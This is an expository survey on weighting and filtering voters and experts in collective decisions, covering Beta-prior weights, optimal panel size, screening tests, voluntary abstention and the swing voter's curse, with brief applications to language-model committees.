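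Two answers per expert, however, identify only the mean and variance of the hit rates, so they cannot distinguish the two-group mixture from Beta(5.0, 3.5). Ten answers per expert help a little, but the two distributions predict score frequencies that differ by at most 2.5 percentage points, so telling them apart would take several hundred experts.

### What a wrong prior costs

The most damaging error in a prior is a wrong mean, and it matters most when records are short. Suppose the chair assumes Beta(6,4), but the experts are near-guessers drawn from Beta(20,20). An expert who was right 8 times out of 10 gets an estimate of 14/20 = 0.70 and a weight of 0.85, when the correct figures are 28/50 = 0.56 and 0.24. After 80 out of 100, the estimate is 0.78 under the chair's prior and 0.71 under the correct one, so the error matters less.

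Even a correct prior makes the estimates worse for some experts. With ten questions and a Beta(6,4) pool, the shrunken estimate has a smaller average squared error than the raw score for experts with hit rates between about 0.34 and 0.81, who make up 88% of the pool. Its error is a quarter as large as the raw score's for an expert at 0.6, but almost three times as large for an expert at 0.9. Nguyen and colleagues cite a classical result that, for binomial data, no shrinkage estimator beats the raw scores for every possible set of true rates. The chair's estimates are more accurate on average, but they underrate the very best experts until those experts have longer records.

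Manino, Tran-Thanh and Jennings (2019), in *Streaming Bayesian Inference for Crowdsourced Classification*, report that exact values of the Beta parameters α and β are not needed in practice. They study crowdsourcing without an answer key, so their method must also infer which past answers were correct.

Abramowitz and Mattei consider an imperfect judge who rates experts by how often the judge and the expert would agree. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the experts', a judge with hit rate q will see an expert with hit rate p as having a hit rate of qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). When q is above 0.5, this shrinks every expert's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, 2q − 1, so the experts stay in the same order. In their example, five experts have hit rates of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Log-odds weights based on the true hit rates achieve 90% accuracy by letting the best expert decide, and equal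 weights achieve 82%. A judge with a hit rate of only 0.6 assigns weights that achieve 89.8%, because the best expert is outvoted only when all four others disagree.

Chairs who learn the answer after each decision can also keep updating, adding one to each expert's α or β. *Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025) studies this situation for committees of language models. Its methods learn the experts' hit rates and use them to choose or weight a committee, whereas older online methods learn to follow the single best expert. Under idealised conditions, the average accuracy lost per question while learning becomes negligible.

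### How often the rule is wrong

Berend and Kontorovich proved that the Beta rule is optimal but could not calculate its error probability or find a useful bound on it, and they posed this as an open problem. This is hard because an expert's weight and vote both depend on the same unknown hit rate. For a small committee, a computer can add up every combination of records and votes, but that gives no general formula.

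Later work removes most of the difficulty. Once the chair has seen the records, the votes are independent, and each is right with probability p̄ᵢ, the updated mean. By the result of Bai and colleagues, the committee's average accuracy is the same as if the p̄ᵢ were the true hit rates. The sharper bound for known hit rates then applies to the p̄ᵢ, and because the experts' records are independent, averaging over all possible records gives

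error ≤ ½ × ∏ E[2√(p̄ᵢ(1 − p̄ᵢ))],

where E averages over the Beta-binomial distribution of expert i's score. Manino and colleagues prove an exponential bound built from the same quantity for crowds without an answer key, valid for any number of answers per worker once the method's conclusions have become nearly certain.

For experts from Beta(6,4), each expert's factor in the error bound is 0.980 without any records, 0.956 with ten-question records and 0.930 if the chair knows the hit rates exactly. The bound falls below 1% with 192 experts who have no records, 87 with ten-question records, or 55 with known hit rates. It is too loose to be useful for small committees. With five experts and ten questions each, the bound is 40%, although a simple majority of five errs only 32% of the time.

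Bai and colleagues also bound how much the chair could gain by learning the true hit rates. If four sources have estimated hit rates of 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.6, the weighted vote is right 84.5% of the time. If each true rate is within 0.05 of its estimate, knowing the true rates would add at most 5 percentage points. In their simulations with every estimate set to 0.7, this gap hardly changed with the number of sources.

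## A panel restricted to its best members

Many committees won't do the work of estimating a separate weight for every voter. A simpler rule ranks the members by their track records, lets only the best k vote, and counts those votes equally. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, describe it as equal weights for the best-performing judges and zero weight for the others. The chair needs only a ranking of the members. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, in *Aggregating Binary Judgments Ranked by Accuracy*, study yes-or-no votes where the chair knows this ranking but not how accurate the experts are.

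Each exclusion raises the panel's average hit rate but leaves fewer votes to cancel one another's errors. A panel of k voters with average edge ē has a total signal of about kē². A newcomer with edge e changes the total to (kē + e)²/(k + 1), which is an improvement exactly when

e/ē > √(k² + k) − k.

The right-hand side is 0.41 for a panel of one, 0.46 for a panel of three, and approaches 1/2 as the panel grows. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2014), in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, derive this condition and summarize it as a rule to add anyone who is not "half bad". A panel of three or more with an average hit rate of 0.7 has an average edge of 0.4, so it should admit a newcomer with a hit rate of 0.6, whose edge is 0.2, but not one with a hit rate of 0.59.

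In their example the best voter has a hit rate of 0.8, and each further voter's excess over 1/2 is 2% smaller than the last one's. Every voter is better than a coin flip, and the sixtieth still has a hit rate of 0.59. In simulations, majority voting is most accurate with the top 61 voters, whose majority is right about 99.8% of the time by the normal approximation. The expected margin of correct over incorrect votes never exceeds 0.6/0.02 = 30, however many people vote, while its standard deviation keeps growing. With 10,000 voters the expected margin is 30, the standard deviation is about 100, and the majority is right only 62% of the time, less often than the best voter alone.

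Goldstein and colleagues give another reason to drop weak voters: strong voters may already have used the weak voters' information. In their model of two people estimating a quantity, the better-informed person sees a private signal and a noisy copy of the other person's signal. The best weight on the less-informed person's estimate can then be negative.

A committee with a training budget faces a similar choice between numbers and quality. In a simple case from *More, better or different?*, a voter's hit rate starts at 1/2 and rises in proportion to study time. If three voters split the time equally, each gains a third of the edge over 1/2 that a single voter would, and for small edges a majority vote multiplies each voter's edge by only 1.5. Together they have half the single voter's edge, so they must learn more than twice as fast to do better.

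### The test for two more members

In *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress*, Revel, Lin and Halpern (2021) replace the normal approximation with an exact test. They assume that the hit rates are known, that voters err independently, and that a congress consists of the k best voters. Since an odd size is always at least as good as the next even one, they ask whether to add the next two best voters together.

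Take a panel of k = 2ℓ + 1. As in a growing jury, two newcomers change the outcome only if the panel is split by a single vote and both side with the minority. If their hit rates are p and p′, they help when

P(ℓ + 1 right)/P(ℓ right) < [p/(1 − p)] × [p′/(1 − p′)].

If all the current members have the same hit rate, the left-hand side is each member's odds of being right. Two equally good newcomers then help if each newcomer's odds exceed the square root of a member's odds, or equivalently if a newcomer's log-odds weight is more than half a member's. Three members at 0.7 each have odds of 2.33, whose square root is 1.53, so the newcomers need a hit rate above 0.604. Adding two people at 0.6 lowers the panel's accuracy from 78.4% to 78.1%, and adding two at 0.65 raises it to 81.0%. "Not half bad" is therefore nearly exact for moderate hit rates, but the exact rule halves the log-odds weight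 rather than the edge.

### Hit rates spread evenly from 0 to 1

Revel and colleagues apply the test to a population of n people with evenly spaced hit rates, where the i-th best has a hit rate of (n + 1 − i)/(n + 1). With 99 people, the best three have hit rates of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. The second and third should join the best person because the product of their odds, 49 × 32.33 ≈ 1,584, exceeds the best person's odds of 99. The error falls from 1% for the best person to 0.11% for the top three and 0.02% for the top five.

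The size of the best panel grows in proportion to the population. For a panel of k, the left-hand side of the test is at most about 4n/k, and the odds of the next two people multiply to about ((n − k)/k)². Adding them helps as long as 4nk is less than (n − k)², which is true until k reaches (3 − 2√2)n, or about 17% of the population. The best panel is at most half the population, because people with hit rates below 1/2 cannot help a panel whose members are all more accurate than a coin flip. Based on simulations, Revel and colleagues conjecture that the best size is close to a quarter of the population.

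A rough calculation points to the same figure. Keeping everyone above a cutoff c leaves a share 1 − c of the population with a mean hit rate of (1 + c)/2. A majority of k such voters errs with a probability that shrinks roughly like (2√(p̄(1 − p̄)))ᵏ, where p̄ is their mean hit rate. Putting in p̄ = (1 + c)/2 turns the bracket into √(1 − c²). The error therefore falls exponentially in n at the rate

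−½ (1 − c) log(1 − c²).

This rate is 0.072 at c = 0.5, 0.098 at c = 2/3, 0.103 at c = 0.76 and 0.083 at c = 0.9. It is highest at c = 0.76, which keeps the top 24% of members. The half-bad rule sets a lower cutoff, c = 2/3, because it does not account for how much less noisy votes become as hit rates approach 1. At that cutoff, the marginal edge 2c − 1 is half the average edge c.

The rough calculation replaces each member's hit rate with the average. We can avoid that step by dividing every member's odds by a common factor r, chosen so that the panel would on average split evenly. In a large panel, r is the left-hand side of the test. At the best cutoff c, r equals the combined odds of the next two people, (c/(1 − c))², and the average of p/(p + r(1 − p)) over hit rates p from c to 1 must be 1/2. Solving gives c = 0.744, so the best panel is the top 25.6% of the population, in line with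 the conjecture.

The exact optimum matters little in this population, though, because the top eleven of the 999 people would reach a wrong majority only about once in 75 billion questions. The result is remarkable mainly because it is counterintuitive. A larger panel is still better even when the best voters are almost infallible and the chair can identify them perfectly.

### Other distributions and other ways of choosing

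Few real populations contain near-infallible people, so Revel and colleagues also draw the hit rates at random from a distribution between L and H, with L below 1/2 and H below 1. They prove that the best panel is still a fixed share of a large population. The left-hand side of the test can never exceed the odds of the best possible member, H/(1 − H), so adding two people always helps if each has odds above the square root of H/(1 − H). With hit rates spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, the best odds are 9 and the square root is 3, or a hit rate of 0.75. Everyone above 0.75 belongs on the panel, which is 0.15/0.8 = 19% of the population. The theorem's upper limit of 81% is loose, since nobody below 1/2 should vote. Solving for c as before, with 0.9 as the upper end, gives a cutoff of 0.658 and a panel of 30% of the population.

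Letting each district send its best member models a legislature more closely than choosing the best k people in the country. Magdon-Ismail and Xia (2018), in *A Mathematical Model for Optimal Decisions in a Representative Democracy*, prove that the best district size is then a constant if the cost of voting doesn't depend on the number of representatives, so the panel again grows in proportion to the population. If hit rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of L people has an average hit rate of L/(L + 1). The panel's probability of error then falls exponentially as the population grows. It falls fastest with districts of six, at a rate of 0.059 per person, compared with 0.103 for a panel of the top quarter of the population. The district system needs about 1.7 times as many people for the same accuracy, because some strong people lose to a stronger neighbour and some weak districts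 send a mediocre member.

### When a small panel beats everyone

Actual congresses are far smaller than these optimal sizes. Across 240 legislatures, Revel and colleagues find that size grows roughly as population to the power 0.36. They therefore ask when a small panel still does better than a vote of the whole population.

If the average hit rate is 1/2 or lower, any panel of people who are better than a coin beats a vote of the whole population. If the average is above 1/2 by a fixed amount, both are almost always right in a large population. The comparison is more interesting when the average exceeds 1/2 by only a√(log n/n), where n is the population size and a is a constant. Revel and colleagues start with a panel of one and draw hit rates from a nearly flat Beta distribution, Beta(1 + 4a√(log n/n), 1). As the population grows, the best individual almost surely beats the vote of the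 whole population if a is below √(1/6) ≈ 0.41, and almost surely loses to it if a is above 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

For 10,000 voters, √(log n/n) is 0.030, so these limits correspond to average hit rates of 51.2% and 52.1%. A direct calculation puts the break-even point between them, at 51.5%. The best of 10,000 people errs about once in 10,000 questions. The number of correct votes has a standard deviation of √(10,000/6) = 41, so for the majority to err equally rarely, the expected number of correct votes must exceed half by 3.7 standard deviations, or 152 votes. If the distribution is tighter, few people have hit rates near 1 and the best individual's advantage shrinks. Starting from Beta(20,20) instead of Beta(1,1) lowers the first limit on a from 0.41 to 0.16.

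Whether a panel of the best n^r members of a population of n, with r between 0 and 1, does better than the whole population depends on the spread of hit rates. In the Beta example, both parameters are about γk, where k is the panel size. A small γ means a wide spread and favours the panel, while a large γ favours the whole population. In a population of a million, r = 0.36 gives a panel of about 145. If hit rates follow roughly Beta(50,50), with a standard deviation of 0.05, the top 145 have an average hit rate of about 69%, and the whole population does better once its average exceeds roughly 50.24%. With Beta(500,500), whose standard deviation is 0.016, the break-even average is about 50.07%. A small congress therefore beats a large electorate of independent voters only when the average voter's hit rate is almost exactly 50%.

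### Choosing the panel with a ten-question test

All of these results assume that the chair can see the hit rates, but in practice the chair sees test scores. In a simplified version of the electorate with informed and uninformed voters, 30% have a hit rate of exactly 0.8 and 70% exactly 0.5. Everyone answers ten questions, and only people with seven or more right may vote.

An informed person passes the test with probability 0.201 + 0.302 + 0.268 + 0.107 = 0.879, and a coin-flipper with probability (120 + 45 + 10 + 1)/1024 = 0.172. Informed people who pass make up 0.3 × 0.879 = 26.4% of the population, and coin-flippers who pass make up 0.7 × 0.172 = 12.0%. The panel therefore contains 38.4% of the population, and 69% of its members are informed. The mean hit rate rises from 0.59 in the population to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.687 = 0.706 on the panel. The signal per original voter is the share kept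 times the squared average edge, or 0.384 × 0.412² = 0.065, which is twice the 0.032 of an unfiltered vote.

| Rule | Share voting | Informed share of voters | Signal per original voter | Original voters needed for 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, equal votes | 100% | 30% | 0.032 | 162 |
| At least 6 of 10 | 55% | 52% | 0.055 | 94 |
| At least 7 of 10 | 38% | 69% | 0.065 | 78 |
| At least 8 of 10 | 24% | 84% | 0.062 | 82 |
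| Best weight for each score | 100% | 30% | 0.073 | 68 |
| Perfect filter | 30% | 100% | 0.108 | 45 |

The best weight for each score is proportional to the probability that someone with that score is informed, which is 0.04 for five correct answers, 0.16 for six, 0.42 for seven, 0.75 for eight, 0.92 for nine and 0.98 for ten. A filter replaces each of these weights with 0 or 1. Keeping only people with seven or more correct answers retains 89% of the signal that the best weights extract from the test. The half-bad rule gives the same cutoff, because people with seven correct answers have just over half the average edge of those with eight or more (0.424 against 0.842/2 = 0.421), while those with six fall far short.

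Most of the remaining loss comes from the test, as comparison with the perfect filter shows. People who pass the ten-question test get 8.0 answers right on average, but their mean hit rate is 0.71. Full weighting could not improve on the perfect filter here, because the uninformed voters' edge is zero.

The filter is harmful when all voters have the same hit rate. If that rate is 0.6, the same cutoff excludes 62% of the voters at random, and the signal per original voter drops from 0.04 to 0.015.

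Shared errors strengthen the case for filtering, because they limit what extra votes can add. With 100 independent voters from this electorate, an equally weighted vote of all 100 is right 96.6% of the time, and a vote of the 38 who pass the test is right 99.7% of the time. If correctness has a correlation of 0.05 between any two voters, the normal approximation gives 77% for all 100 and 95% for the 38. The panel's advantage would shrink if people who do well on the test tended to make the same mistakes.

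### Experiments with small chosen crowds

In January 2006 the Wall Street Journal named Sung Won Sohn the most accurate of about fifty economists over the previous six months. His next forecasts of growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) use the story to explain why people should not simply follow the best member of a panel. They used existing data to compare following the judge with the best record so far, averaging the few judges with the best records, and averaging everyone. One dataset contained 31,700 numerical estimates by nearly 1,400 participants in laboratory studies. The other contained about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators by professional economists from 1969 to 2009.

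Mannes and colleagues found that small crowds of three to six judges consistently beat the best member and did as well as the whole panel or better. The journal version, published in 2014, covers 90 data sets and recommends five judges. The whole crowd often tied with the small one, which fits the theory. A small crowd gains when records identify real differences in skill, and when they do not, three to five judges still provide most of the benefit of averaging. They also cite earlier studies in which people could not reliably identify the best member of a group but could identify its better members, which is all a top-five rule requires. However, the data are numerical estimates, where errors in opposite directions cancel, so these crowd sizes do not carry over directly to yes-or-no votes.

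Goldstein and colleagues tested much larger crowds, using data from an online fantasy soccer game. About 2.5 million people managed imaginary teams in the 2012/13 season, and each week every manager named one player as captain, whose points counted double. The researchers collected the weekly captain choices of 100,000 randomly selected managers, of whom 61,635 had played in earlier seasons. They ranked these managers with a model that used only past seasons, and each week they took the captain that the top k managers picked most often.

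| Whose choice of captain | Points over the season |
|---|---|
| One manager chosen at random | 212 on average |
| One manager chosen at random from the top 100 | 277 on average |
| Most popular choice among all 61,635 | about 280 |
| Most popular choice among the top k, for any k up to 10,000 | more than 300 |

Of the top 10,000 managers, 93% scored no more than 300 points individually, so the panel beat nearly all of its own members. Past experience and rank explained only about a fifth of the variation in managers' scores, but this was enough to make filtering worthwhile. Weighting managers by predicted quality gave only a slight further gain. The evidence comes from one season of choices among hundreds of players, and managers could pick a captain only from their own team.

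Removing weak judges also improved forecasts of current events. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* analyses forecasts of almost 200 events by 1,233 judges. Its method scores each judge by their contribution to the group's performance and gives weight only to those who contribute positively. This method beat both an unweighted average and weights based on each judge's absolute performance, and a second study replicated the result with economic forecasts from the European Central Bank.

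Screening tests have produced smaller gains. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in which 114 students took standard face-recognition tests and a simulation of passport officers' work, comparing an applicant's photograph with similar faces. A week later the students repeated the simulation with new faces. Scores on the tests ranged from chance to perfect, but the researchers found the benefits of selection "surprisingly modest". Averaging the answers of selected people improved accuracy further.

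The reason is that test scores only partly predict later performance. The better of the two standard tests had a correlation of 0.46 with the passport task a week later, and the first round of the passport task itself had a correlation of 0.60. The top quarter on any test average about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean on that test. If the chair selects them with the standard test, their expected average on the later task is only about 0.46 × 1.27 = 0.58 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting on the task itself raises this to 0.76, so a test that resembles the real work is more useful than a general one.

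Forecasters can also be screened by their written explanations. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used a language model to rate more than 55,000 explanations of forecasts for sixty patterns of reasoning. A score based on the ratings correlated at 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy, though past accuracy predicted later accuracy better. The score identified likely underperformers more reliably than it distinguished the very best forecasters, so it is better suited to a rule that drops a crowd's worst forecasters than to one that picks the top three.

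Other evidence favours the single best member over the crowd. *Crowd IQ* (2024) combines participants' answers to an intelligence test by majority vote and other methods. The combined score levelled off at about 115 with 14 participants, but the highest individual score kept rising as the crowd grew. The crowd could beat its smartest member only when the participants had similar scores.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for forecasts of how new ventures would do. The best of 20 language models reached a correlation of 0.74. Pooling all 20, pooling the top three and pooling humans' forecasts all gave lower correlations. Pooling the best two models gave 0.77, but the gain was not statistically significant.

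But the researchers knew which model was best only after the outcomes were in, so that model's score includes some luck, as Sohn's did. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) compares pools of weaker language models with the strongest one. It also selects the strongest model and the pool members by their scores on the test questions, and it calls the comparison retrospective for that reason. A chair who must choose in advance faces a harder problem. The fantasy soccer study is closer to that problem because it ranked managers on earlier seasons alone.

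## A vote in which people who doubt their own judgement abstain

An organiser who filters voters needs a ranking or a test. Voters can also filter themselves, since a committee member who has often misjudged similar questions can abstain. This spares the organiser the work, but it succeeds only if voters have some idea of how often they are right.

### Practice, confidence and a threshold

Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, models agents, either people or programs, that learn about their hit rates from practice. Each agent has a fixed hit rate that it does not know, and starts with a Beta distribution as its belief about that rate. It answers T − 1 practice questions, is told after each one whether it was right, and adds one to α if it was or to β if it was not. Before the final question, it calculates its *confidence*, the probability under its updated belief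 that its hit rate is above 1/2. It votes if its confidence exceeds a threshold τ and otherwise abstains. The majority of the votes cast decides, and a tie counts as a failure.

An agent that starts with Beta(1,1) and gets three of five practice questions right ends up with Beta(4,3). By the coin-tossing shortcut, the probability below 1/2 under this distribution equals the chance of at least four heads in six tosses, (15 + 6 + 1)/64 = 0.344. The agent's confidence is therefore 1 − 0.344 = 0.656, so it votes if τ is 0.5 and abstains if τ is 0.75.

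Confidence rises with every correct answer, so the rule amounts to a minimum score. With n = T − 1 practice questions, an agent with hit rate p ends up voting with probability

q(p) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k for which 1 − I½(α + k, β + n − k) > τ.

Karge simulated this process 2,000 times for each setting, with 19 practice questions. Half the agents had a hit rate of 0.75 and half 0.35, for an average of 0.55. With flat starting beliefs and τ = 0.5, an agent votes if it gets at least ten of the 19 right. A strong agent does so with probability 0.991 and a weak one with probability 0.087. For 50 agents, the expected margin of correct over wrong votes is 25 × 0.5 × 0.991 − 25 × 0.3 × 0.087 = 11.7, compared with 5 if everyone votes. By the normal approximation, the majority is right about 99% of the time with abstention and 73% without it.

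Karge's simulations show the same pattern. Agents who could abstain did better than the same agents did when all of them had to vote, and better than a pool in which everyone had a hit rate of 0.55. Their advantage disappeared at very high thresholds, which even strong agents seldom reach after 19 questions.

A threshold of 0.5 lets half the coin-flippers vote, because a coin-flipper gets at least ten of 19 answers right exactly half the time, and more practice doesn't change that. This weakness isn't visible in Karge's two groups. In an electorate where 30% of voters are right with probability 0.8 and 70% with probability 0.5, a threshold of τ = 0.5 raises the signal per original voter from 0.032 to only 0.050. At τ = 0.9 a voter needs at least 13 correct answers, which 93% of the informed voters and 8% of the coin-flippers achieve, and the signal rises to 0.083.

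### A guarantee that weakens with practice

Karge also proves a lower bound on the group's accuracy. Let M be the expected margin, the sum of (2pᵢ − 1)qᵢ over the agents, where pᵢ is an agent's hit rate and qᵢ its chance of voting. The majority is then right with probability at least

1 − exp(−M² / (2 Σ [(T − 1)(2pᵢ − 1)² + 4])).

He derives it by imagining that every agent's answers are revealed one at a time and that a forecast of the final margin is revised after each. A practice answer can change only the agent's chance of voting, so it moves the forecast by at most |2pᵢ − 1|. An answer to the final question moves it by at most 2. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far the total of such steps can stray from its expected value. The limit depends on the sum of the squared maximum steps, which is the expression in the denominator.

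The bound assumes that hit rates stay the same from practice to the final vote, that agents err independently of each other and from question to question, and that agents always learn the right answer. It also requires M to be positive, although this condition is missing from the theorem.

Every practice question adds a term to the denominator, so the guarantee can weaken even as the agents learn more about their own reliability. The table shows this for Karge's 50 agents with flat starting beliefs and τ = 0.5.

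| Practice questions | Strong agents who vote | Weak agents who vote | Accuracy | Karge's bound | Simpler bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 35% | 90% | 10% | 37% |
| 9 | 95% | 17% | 98% | 18% | 67% |
| 19 | 99% | 9% | 99% | 17% | 75% |
| 99 | 100% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 7% | 79% |

Karge's bound peaks at around eleven practice questions, so an organiser who chose the number of questions that maximises the bound would stop too early. A low bound does not mean that the group is unreliable. With 19 practice questions, the bound guarantees 99% accuracy only for groups of about 1,200 agents or more.

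A bound can be derived without the practice terms. Since the agents are independent, their final votes are independent numbers of +1, 0 or −1, and the standard Hoeffding inequality gives an accuracy of at least 1 − exp(−M²/(2N)) for N agents with expected margin M. This simpler bound, shown in the last column, rises whenever the expected margin does and guarantees 99% accuracy from about 170 agents. Karge plans to look for tighter bounds by taking the variance of the steps into account.

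His other theorem, which extends Condorcet's result, states that accuracy tends to 1 as the group grows if the average hit rate stays above 1/2 by a fixed amount and every agent with a hit rate of at least 1/2 has some minimum chance of voting. The proof is sound if all agents have the same starting belief and threshold, because better agents are then always more likely to vote. If starting beliefs differ, the theorem can fail.

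Karge simulated agents whose starting beliefs contradicted their abilities and found that abstention still helped. In his illustration, each starting belief has a weight of eight pseudo-counts, so a strong agent starts at Beta(2,6). To vote, a strong agent then needs 12 correct answers out of 19 and a weak agent needs nine. The expected margin per agent is 0.20, compared with 0.10 without abstention.

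But suppose the mistaken beliefs are worth 30 pseudo-counts. Strong agents then start at Beta(7.5, 22.5) and need 18 correct answers to vote, which 3.1% of them get. Weak agents start at Beta(19.5, 10.5) and need six, which 70% get. The expected margin per agent is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.031 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.703 = −0.098, so a large group is almost certain to be wrong, even though it meets both conditions of the theorem. Karge's bound squares the margin, which removes the minus sign. For 10,000 such agents it gives a probability of at least 99.9% that the group is right.

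### The proposed use for language models

Karge suggests using the method against *hallucinations*, the confident but false statements that language models produce. He starts from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), in which Kalai and colleagues argue that grading answers only as right or wrong rewards a model for guessing and penalises it for admitting ignorance. In Karge's scheme, several models, or several lines of reasoning from one model, would answer practice questions with feedback, and only the confident ones would vote on whether a statement is true. The same formula gives an upper limit on the chance that the group accepts a false statement.

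Karge has not tested this on language models and leaves it to future work. The assumption of independent errors is the most doubtful part, particularly when several lines of reasoning come from one model, because they share whatever the model has learned wrongly. A gate based on past scores also can't prevent an error that all the agents make on one unusual question. Karge lists correlated errors among the things he still wants to model.

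### The swing voter's curse

Karge's agents compare their own reliability with that of a coin toss, but a voter who cares about the outcome should compare it with that of the other people who will vote. McMurray (2013) works out what such voters do in *Aggregating Information by Voting*. Everyone in his electorate wants the better of two policies to win, and voting is free. Each citizen independently draws a hit rate between 1/2 and 1 from a distribution that everyone knows, and each knows their own rate. The number of citizens is random, so nobody knows whether it is odd or even.

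A person whose judgement is little or no better than a coin flip may do better to abstain. A vote matters only when it changes the result. A vote for the better policy can do so if that policy is tied or one vote behind, and a vote for the worse policy can do so if the better one is tied or one vote ahead. The other voters are right more often than wrong, so the better policy is more likely to be one ahead than one behind. A mistaken vote is therefore more likely to be decisive than a correct one. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer named this the *swing voter's curse* in 1996.

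Let R be the probability that a correct vote would be decisive and W the probability that a wrong one would be. A citizen with hit rate p should vote if pR > (1 − p)W, that is, if the odds p/(1 − p) exceed W/R. In equilibrium, citizens vote if their hit rate is above some threshold T and abstain if it is below.

In a large electorate the threshold has a simple form. Let m be the average hit rate of those who vote. The better policy is m/(1 − m) times as likely to be one vote ahead as one behind, and the probability of a tie is close to the geometric mean of the two. The ratio W/R therefore approaches the square root of m/(1 − m), and the threshold satisfies

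T/(1 − T) = √(m/(1 − m)), or equivalently m = T²/(T² + (1 − T)²).

In other words, the weakest voter's log-odds weight is half that of a voter with the average hit rate. Revel and colleagues use the same standard to test whether to add two members to a panel of equals, but here the voters apply it to themselves.

If hit rates are spread evenly between 1/2 and 1, the average hit rate above T is (1 + T)/2, which gives odds of (1 + T)/(1 − T). Setting these odds equal to T²/(1 − T)² gives 1 − T² = T², so T = √(1/2) ≈ 0.707. The share who vote is (1 − 0.707)/0.5 ≈ 59%. McMurray also considers an electorate with few experts and one in which even the best citizen has a hit rate of only 0.51. A density that falls linearly to zero reproduces his figures for both.

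| Hit rates | Average citizen | Threshold | Average voter | Share who vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even from 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 59% |
| Falling from 0.5 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 52% |
| Falling from 0.5 to 0.51 | 0.5033 | 0.5025 | 0.505 | 56% |

In all three cases some citizens of below-average ability vote, however large the electorate. McMurray thinks the last case is the most realistic, because an average hit rate of 0.85 among voters would produce a winning margin of 71 percentage points, while real public elections are usually close. Participation depends on how much people differ in ability. If all hit rates are equal, everyone votes, and if citizens are either infallible or clueless, only the infallible vote.

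He also considers an electorate in which 20% are infallible and the other 80% have reliabilities spread evenly between 1/2 and 1. He calculates a threshold of 0.75 and a turnout of 60%, but his average gives the infallible citizens a weight of 20% among voters, and their share is larger than that because others abstain. With the correct weights, the shares casting right and wrong votes are 1 − 0.8T² and 0.8(1 − T)², so T² = 1/1.6, which gives a threshold of 0.79 and a turnout of about 54%. As he argues, moderately informed people still vote, but fewer do than he calculates.

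The rule separates the informed and uninformed groups well in the electorate where 30% of hit rates follow Beta(16,4) and 70% follow Beta(20,20). The threshold is about 0.68, and 28% of citizens vote, nearly all of them informed. The signal per citizen is 0.111, compared with 0.032 when everyone votes and 0.134 with the best weights. If 30% had a hit rate of exactly 0.8 and the rest flipped coins, the threshold would be 2/3, which Karge's agents could use as their critical level instead of 1/2. An agent that starts from a flat prior and answers 19 practice questions is more likely than not to have a hit rate above 2/3 if it gets at least 13 right. It needs the same minimum score to be 90% confident of beating a coin.

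### Why the equilibrium is the best level of turnout

McMurray proves that the abstention rule that gives citizens the highest chance of choosing the better policy is an equilibrium. All citizens share one goal, so if one of them could do better by departing from this rule, the whole group would do better too, and the rule would not be the best.

In a large electorate with an average of n citizens, the probability of a wrong result falls roughly as exp(−n(√v₊ − √v₋)²), where v₊ and v₋ are the shares of citizens who cast a right and a wrong vote. If a few more people with hit rate p vote, v₊ rises in proportion to p and v₋ in proportion to 1 − p. This increases (√v₊ − √v₋)² exactly when p/(1 − p) is greater than √(v₊/v₋), which is the equilibrium condition. In the first example, (√v₊ − √v₋)² is 0.134 if everyone votes and 0.172 if only people with hit rates above the threshold of 0.71 vote,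 so universal voting needs 28% more citizens for the same very low error rate.

Persuading people below the threshold to vote therefore makes the result less reliable, and so does discouraging people just above it from voting. The marginal voter in the third example is right only 50.25% of the time, but the average voter is right only 50.5% of the time, and many such weak votes add up. Weighting each vote by the log-odds that the voter is right would make the result more reliable still, but a citizen in an ordinary election can only cast a full vote or abstain.

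McMurray's claim that some abstention is always best depends on the size of the electorate being random. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) studies groups of a fixed, known size that include some recognised experts. If the size is odd and everyone else votes, one person's vote matters only when the others are tied, so anyone more accurate than a coin flip should vote. Universal voting is therefore also an equilibrium. Mooers and colleagues prove that in some such groups it beats every equilibrium with abstention. Where abstention helps, they find gains of only one to three percent unless the experts are far better informed than everyone else.

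In McMurray's model, citizens know their own hit rates, which he admits is implausible. He argues that uncertainty about these rates would change little, but that overconfidence would raise turnout. If people overrate themselves and expect others to do the same, more of them vote than should.

### Do people abstain when they should?

Field studies show that informed people vote more. McMurray cites a Copenhagen referendum on restructuring local government, in which turnout was higher in districts that had already tried the policy. He also cites higher turnout among Delhi residents who had received report cards on candidates. This evidence fits his model, but it also fits the simpler idea that uninformed people don't think voting is worth the trip. Voters who skip some of the contests on the ballot are better evidence, because they have already made the trip. They are less informed on average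 than voters who complete the ballot.

Laboratory experiments can remove the cost of voting. In the first test of the swing voter's curse, Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey had participants guess which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. One held three red and nine white balls, and the other held three yellow and nine white. Each participant drew a ball from the chosen jar. A coloured ball revealed the answer, while a white one revealed nothing. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) reports that participants acted as if they understood the curse, though not perfectly, and that turnout and the quality of decisions closely followed the theory. *Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections* found substantial abstention in larger groups as well.

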